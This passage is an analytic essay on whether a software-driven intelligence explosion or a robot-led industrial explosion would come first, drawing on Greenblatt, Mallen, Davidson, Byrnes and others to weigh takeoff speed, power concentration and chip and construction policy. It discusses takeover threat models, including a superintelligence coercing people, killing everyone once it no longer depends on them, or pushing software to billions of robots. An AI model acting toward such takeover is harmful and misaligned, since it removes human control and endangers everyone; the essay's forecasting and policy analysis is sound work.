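Davidson finds stronger evidence for some parts of the loop than for others. About two years' worth of progress on the ECI produced far more research labour than he had expected, so better models seem to make much better researchers. The evidence that more labour can overcome a shortage of compute is weaker. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, but progress could still hit a limit at several times today's pace. This evidence is also much weaker if Tadepalli is right about compute for experiments,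 which is separate from training compute, and it doesn't show how many new algorithms depend on scale. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

### The odds on which comes first

Greenblatt and Mallen think that if AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, takeover-capable AI without massive compute automation is about 75 per cent likely to be feasible and about 60 per cent likely to happen. The two figures are close because chip factories are slow to build, so developers who can do without new ones probably won't wait for them.

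Greenblatt gave a lower estimate, about 50 per cent, for a software-driven takeoff that delivers more than 500 times the effective compute expected from the existing trend, or roughly five extra years of software progress. He raised this to perhaps 60 per cent after the discussion of how much gains in capability are worth. Other routes to takeover-capable AI, such as a single large algorithmic advance, account for the difference between these figures and 75 per cent.

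One participant thought the odds were too high because AI progress has always come from expanding hardware, algorithms and spending together. Chip production has always expanded more slowly than algorithms have improved, so the historical trend already includes that difference. The participant therefore saw no reason for algorithms to outpace hardware by more than usual just as AI becomes dangerous.

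The reply is that the historical trend can't include a feedback loop that has only just begun, because algorithms didn't do research in the past. Better language models now help people invent their successors, which better image classifiers didn't do in 2015. The objection still holds if past software gains depended on larger computers, because millions of AI researchers with fixed hardware would then lack the source of many earlier discoveries. Recent history only partly supports the objection. Progress in capabilities sped up in 2024 even as growth in sales of AI compute slowed from about sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, although chips bought during the faster period were still coming into use.

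In the later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. He expected 90 per cent reliability only on tasks of this kind that take people hours or days. AI research includes many easy-to-check tasks that need few new ideas, but it also involves deciding what to try, and the results of those decisions can take months to judge.

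The events of 2026 favour software in one respect. AI has already measurably sped up AI research, while compute production is still on trend and people still build the fabs. If AI fully automates research in 2027 or 2028, it will do so before 2030, the earliest date in Nesov's timetable for generally useful robots. Industry could then come first only if the software loop stalled for years because of a compute shortage, slow learning or a deliberate halt.

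Greenblatt and Mallen's 60 per cent estimate implies that the chance of an industrial explosion coming first, with robots building robots, is below 40 per cent, even if AI surpasses top experts before 2040. The remaining 40 per cent also includes futures in which AI never becomes capable of takeover, and others in which revenue from AI pays human crews to build the chip factories.

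## What would the order change about takeoff speed and the balance of power?

An industrial explosion that came first would slow the approach to superintelligence, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. It could also speed up the last step, because after a late software breakthrough, AI would have far more chips to run on and a large robot workforce to direct. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish two kinds of speed. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effect on the world increases over the same period.

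Two hypothetical timelines show how the speeds can differ. In the first, a software-driven takeoff produces superintelligence in 2029, but the world doesn't reach a billion robots until 2037, so superintelligent AI has to rely on people for most physical work for eight years. In the second, the world reaches a billion robots in 2042, and superintelligence follows in 2044. Superintelligence arrives fifteen years later than in the first timeline, but it can act on the physical world almost at once because the robots already exist.

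The eight-year gap in the software-first history could be much shorter. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which software improves at least a millionfold, mostly within months. AI then becomes good enough at engineering to cut the delays in making chips and building fabs, so industrial growth starts quickly.

The gap matters for safety because AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive. If it killed everyone, nobody would run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that this dependence would protect anyone for long, arguing in *Foom & Doom 1* that AI could restart the world's industry by itself after very little preparation. If he is wrong, people would have some protection for years after a software-driven takeoff, but an industrial explosion would remove it before superintelligence arrived.

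### What would a thousand times as much compute add?

Suppose AI researchers discover how to make AI learn as fast as it thinks, and that with today's compute, the new AI would need another year of research to reach superintelligence. The same discovery could instead come after an industrial explosion has multiplied the world's chips a thousandfold.

| | Today's compute | A thousand times as much |
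|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 20 million | 20 billion |
| AI workers, if each needs as much computing as a brain | 40 million | 40 billion |
| Time for the remaining research, if only experiments speed up | 1 year | About 3 weeks |
| Time for the remaining research, if the number of AI researchers also rises a thousandfold | 1 year | A little over a day |

The times are extrapolated from Greenblatt's guess that ten times as much compute makes research 2.5 times as fast. At that rate, a thousand times as much compute makes research about 16 times as fast. Having a thousand times as many researchers multiplies this by the earlier factor of 18, for a total of nearly 300. This is a long extrapolation from a guess about a tenfold change, and it ignores the latency wall, so a few days or weeks is more believable than one day.

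The number of AI workers is uncertain too. Epoch AI found that dividing OpenAI's compute by the brain's computing speed gives about 100,000 workers, about 500 times fewer than its own method. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million copies of leading models at once, or billions of copies of the more efficient open models. But whichever method is right, a thousand times as many chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same AI.

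Compute can also make each copy more capable, and here the conclusions depend most on how capability scales. In Dwarkesh's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model took a little over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3. He thinks that with today's methods but only GPT-3's compute, developers could train a model about as good as the best of three years ago. By these estimates, a thousandfold difference in training compute is worth about three years of recent progress. Davidson and colleagues similarly treat a thousandfold increase in effective compute as roughly equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One such jump beyond human level would be a large advance, but a new learning algorithm might gain much more or much less from extra compute than language models do.

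Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to need so little compute that a single gaming graphics card could train and run one as capable and as fast as a person. By that estimate, the world already has enough chips for hundreds of millions of them. Nesov also thinks current compute is probably enough for a takeover. If they are right, the last step is already possible with existing chips, and waiting for industry to grow would only make it faster.

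Having many robots would matter however capability scales. Few capable robots exist today, so a superintelligence that appeared now would have to persuade, pay or coerce people to do nearly all physical work. After an industrial explosion, it could instead send new software to billions of robots. Their owners might refuse to install it, and some robots might lack the computing power to run it, but nobody would have to build a new factory first.

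### Would either path count as a slow takeoff?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a widely used definition of slow takeoff in 2018. It requires world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so growth would average about 19 per cent a year for four years before reaching 100 per cent. The whole process could take less than a decade, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved the word "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

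AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. It found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. In the clearer case, output doubled in 1,000 years although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Output has therefore nearly always accelerated gradually, but the exceptions came around the rise of farming, and that transition may be a better guide to an AI takeoff than periods of gradual growth.

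An industry-first path would normally meet Christiano's definition. Suppose the robot industry starts at 2 per cent of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. If world output starts at 100, it reaches 112 after two years and 245 after six, more than doubling in four years. It can't double in a single year until robots multiply faster, because the robot industry itself only just doubles each year and the rest of the economy grows far more slowly.

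Learning could make that happen surprisingly early. If the robot industry's doubling time halves after every three doublings, as in the middle case of the earlier learning-curve calculation, world output rises from 123 in the third year to 174 in the fourth and 626 in the fifth. Output more than triples in a year before any four-year doubling is complete. Construction delays would probably make the jump less abrupt, but an industrial explosion that was visible years in advance might still fail the test.

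On a software-first path, economic output might hardly change while AI became superintelligent inside a few data centres. In the exchange Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth to stay around 5 per cent a year until superintelligence abruptly ends the world. One of his reasons is that institutions keep useful technology out of the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so AI that did it in an hour would save little time, because most of the remaining time goes to approval and manufacturing.

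Under Christiano's definition, a sudden leap in capability could still count as a slow takeoff if the superintelligence used its abilities cautiously, or if people controlled it. Better management of human workers might roughly double output within a few years, before robots sped up growth. The definition measures what the slides call impact takeoff speed and only loosely tracks capabilities takeoff speed. It is therefore useful for dating the change in the economy, but not for determining when AI became dangerous.

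### Would the world see it coming and be able to respond?

Greenblatt and Mallen care about massive compute automation because of its political effects. If OpenAI were selling AI labour to ASML and greatly speeding up chip production, it would be obvious to the world that AI was transformative. AI companies would have to wait for new fabs before they could go much further. They would also depend on ASML and its home country, the Netherlands, which could demand a say in how AI developed and might press for measures against a takeover by AI or by a small group of people.

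The timing matters because governments need proof of AI's power while they can still respond effectively. In the comments, Greenblatt suggests defining takeover-capable AI as AI so powerful that plausible steps by human institutions over the next few months could no longer prevent a takeover. Proof would be of little use after that point, and an industrial explosion that came first would provide it earlier.

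Factories are easier to observe than algorithms. Epoch AI could assess Huawei's Horinger data centre from satellite images, whereas METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the speed-up in Anthropic's research. Outsiders could count robots and fabs without permission, but they would learn about a software-driven takeoff largely from the companies involved.

An industrial explosion may at first look like an ordinary boom, so people could see more factories going up without knowing why. Greenblatt and Mallen also concede that people might find new fabs funded by AI's earnings less convincing than seeing AI do the work itself. The clearest sign would probably be job losses among factory and construction workers, which would get politicians' attention even if no one were tracking the number of chips.

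Governments might also see the change clearly and still race. Yudkowsky points to the Covid pandemic, which everyone knew about. Regulators still kept to their usual pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He warns against imagining that a shock will make politicians adopt whatever policies one already favours. Similarly, on a smaller scale, data centres have already provoked lawsuits and a state moratorium, but over issues such as turbine permits, not AI seizing power. Since robots that can build factories can probably build weapons too, an industrial explosion would give rival states a military reason to speed up.

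Epoch AI estimates that a major expansion of an existing fab takes about two years, and a new fab takes longer. That wait would delay AI companies only if they need chips from those fabs, and ordinary investors may already have paid for enough chips. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2027 is 33 million models working at once, which is thousands of times the number of researchers at a leading AI company.

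Most of those chips belong to other firms, and Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute. Getting chips from other firms slows a developer less than building a fab would. Greenblatt and Mallen describe a route to takeover-capable AI in which a developer uses its revenue, or money raised through an impressive demonstration, to pay for many more existing chips. In that case, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would have the bargaining power, and ASML might not.

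ASML's influence is limited even when developers need new fabs. It can refuse to deliver more EUV machines, but chipmakers can keep using the ones they have. The Netherlands might not be free to decide alone who gets the machines, since the United States has already used export controls to keep advanced chipmaking tools out of China. ASML might also simply charge more instead of refusing to sell. If AI became good enough at engineering, it could help a competitor build lithography machines, although that would take years too.

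Greenblatt and Mallen's argument is therefore strongest when AI is plainly useful, not yet able to take over, and unable to improve much further without new factories, which is close to Nesov's scenario. It is much weaker if the chips from the investment boom are enough for that improvement. Greenblatt and Mallen are unsure whether an increase of three times above trend, instead of ten, would produce the effects they describe. If it would, governments and suppliers might get their opportunity sooner.

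### Who would gain?

Davidson and colleagues connect each type of intelligence explosion to the people who own what it needs.

| Type of explosion | Who controls it | Countries most involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip industry | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
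| Full-stack, including chip production | Owners of chips, algorithms, chip factories and much of heavy industry | Also China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

In a large enough software explosion, power could end up with one country or even one company, because a small lead would grow very quickly. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the companies with the most chips don't always have the best algorithms. Anthropic, for example, uses an Amazon data centre. A laboratory that made a breakthrough might have to share its gains with the company that owns its data centre, unless it could get far enough ahead on the chips it already controlled.

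Chip owners would also do well while AI could do valuable work but people still had to build the fabs. Clark reports Dwarkesh's calculation that if one H100 could run a software engineer of human ability, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the market price at the time. At that rate, the world's present chips would earn about $5 trillion a year. They couldn't all earn that much at once, because 20 million new software engineers would drive down the price of software engineering. Dwarkesh expects the high rents to end when robots take over the supply chain and the price of chips falls towards the cost of materials and tools.

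The advantage would then shift to countries that can build quickly. Davidson and colleagues name China and Saudi Arabia, which they think combine a strong industrial base with permissive regulation, and suggest that authoritarian states may generally have this advantage over democracies. China's shortage of advanced chips would matter less in a contest over steel, motors and solar panels than in one over algorithms, but it would still matter because robots need computing power too.

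Power might not stay spread out during an industrial explosion. If two countries start with equal robot industries, but one approves new factories quickly and doubles its industry every year while the other takes two years to double, the faster country will have 32 times as much industry after ten years. Early differences in permits, energy and willingness to reinvest could therefore concentrate power almost as much as a lead in software, although rivals would have years to notice and change their policies.

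Ordinary people could also lose much of their influence even if power were spread among dozens of competing companies and states. Workers have influence because they can strike and because governments depend on them for taxes and soldiers. Robots could weaken that influence if they replaced most workers before superintelligence arrived.

A late software breakthrough could then concentrate power again if the laboratory that made it had access to a large share of the world's chips. The laboratory's rivals would be better prepared than today's governments, with billions of capable AI workers of their own and years of experience in using them. An industrial explosion would therefore leave the rest of the world better able to resist a single winner, but a laboratory that did win would take over a larger economy.

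### Policies on chips, energy and construction

Governments have more ways to control an industrial explosion than a software-driven takeoff. They can withhold permits for fabs, restrict exports of lithography machines or limit power for data centres, and they can see whether builders comply. Each of these measures delays superintelligence if AI needs new factories to keep improving. If existing chips are enough, the measures come too late, and governments would have to control how companies use those chips.

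If industry goes first, a country that limited construction on its own would lose factories to places that welcomed them, and it could fall behind permanently. If software goes first, the location of new factories would matter much less, because the contest might end before they opened.

Critics of early limits worry that limiting hardware would leave software as the faster route. They are partly right, but the limit would slow software too. If research compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a three-year freeze would leave researchers with one sixty-fourth of the compute they would have had. On Greenblatt's figures, they would then work about five times more slowly than without the freeze. The limit would slow industry more, though, and companies might move money and talented people from hardware to algorithms, so any takeoff that still happened would be more likely to take place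 inside a few laboratories, without the visible factories and dependence on suppliers that Greenblatt and Mallen value.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on whether the software loop is strong enough for AI to keep improving itself with a fixed number of chips. If it isn't, a limit on chips could hold AI near human ability for many years. If it is, the limit might remove the slower, more public route and leave the faster one open. Davidson and colleagues put the odds that the loop is strong enough at about even.

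The effect also depends on what the policy limits. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz point out that a ban on large training runs enlarges the compute overhang. If developers stopped such runs for three years while the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would restart with about 16 times as many chips. A limit on making chips has the opposite effect, because the stock stops growing or shrinks as old chips wear out. A government that allowed an industrial explosion but banned large training runs would create the largest overhang.

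An overhang is dangerous only if somebody can suddenly use it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that an overhang doesn't matter as long as the limits are stable and nobody can evade them. It also asks whether laboratories could scale up their training quickly once the limits ended. They might need time to find the right settings for much larger models. A government could also raise the limit in small steps, so that developers never got all the extra compute at once.

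Hadshar and Lintz use the overhang to argue for developing AGI sooner. The stock of chips is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, so an early AGI would have less room for a sudden jump. They also consider time during takeoff more valuable than time before it, because people can then study the systems that pose the danger. On If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls racing ahead for this reason suicidal, because researchers are too far from knowing how to align AI.

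The case for hurrying to build AGI has weakened as the buildout has enlarged the world's stock of chips. If that stock is already large enough for a breakthrough to produce AI beyond human control, hurrying can't avoid the overhang, and it leaves researchers less time to work on safety. If AI still needs a much larger stock, slowing chip production would keep the overhang small without bringing AGI any closer.

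Nearly all of these policies would be much less effective if Byrnes is right. If a new kind of AI needed only a gaming graphics card, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it, and he thinks that knowing what runs in every giant data centre would then help only slightly. Few researchers share his expectation, but even a hundredfold cut in the cost of training could cause similar trouble, because many companies that no one had thought worth monitoring could then afford to train dangerous models.

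A government that expected industry to go first also could not rely on construction controls alone, because the last step in Nesov's scenario is a new algorithm that would run on existing chips. By then, rules about who may install a new model on a large cluster, or in millions of robots, would matter more than permits for the next fab. Governments would have to write those rules while AI was still learning slowly, because they might have only weeks to act after the breakthrough.
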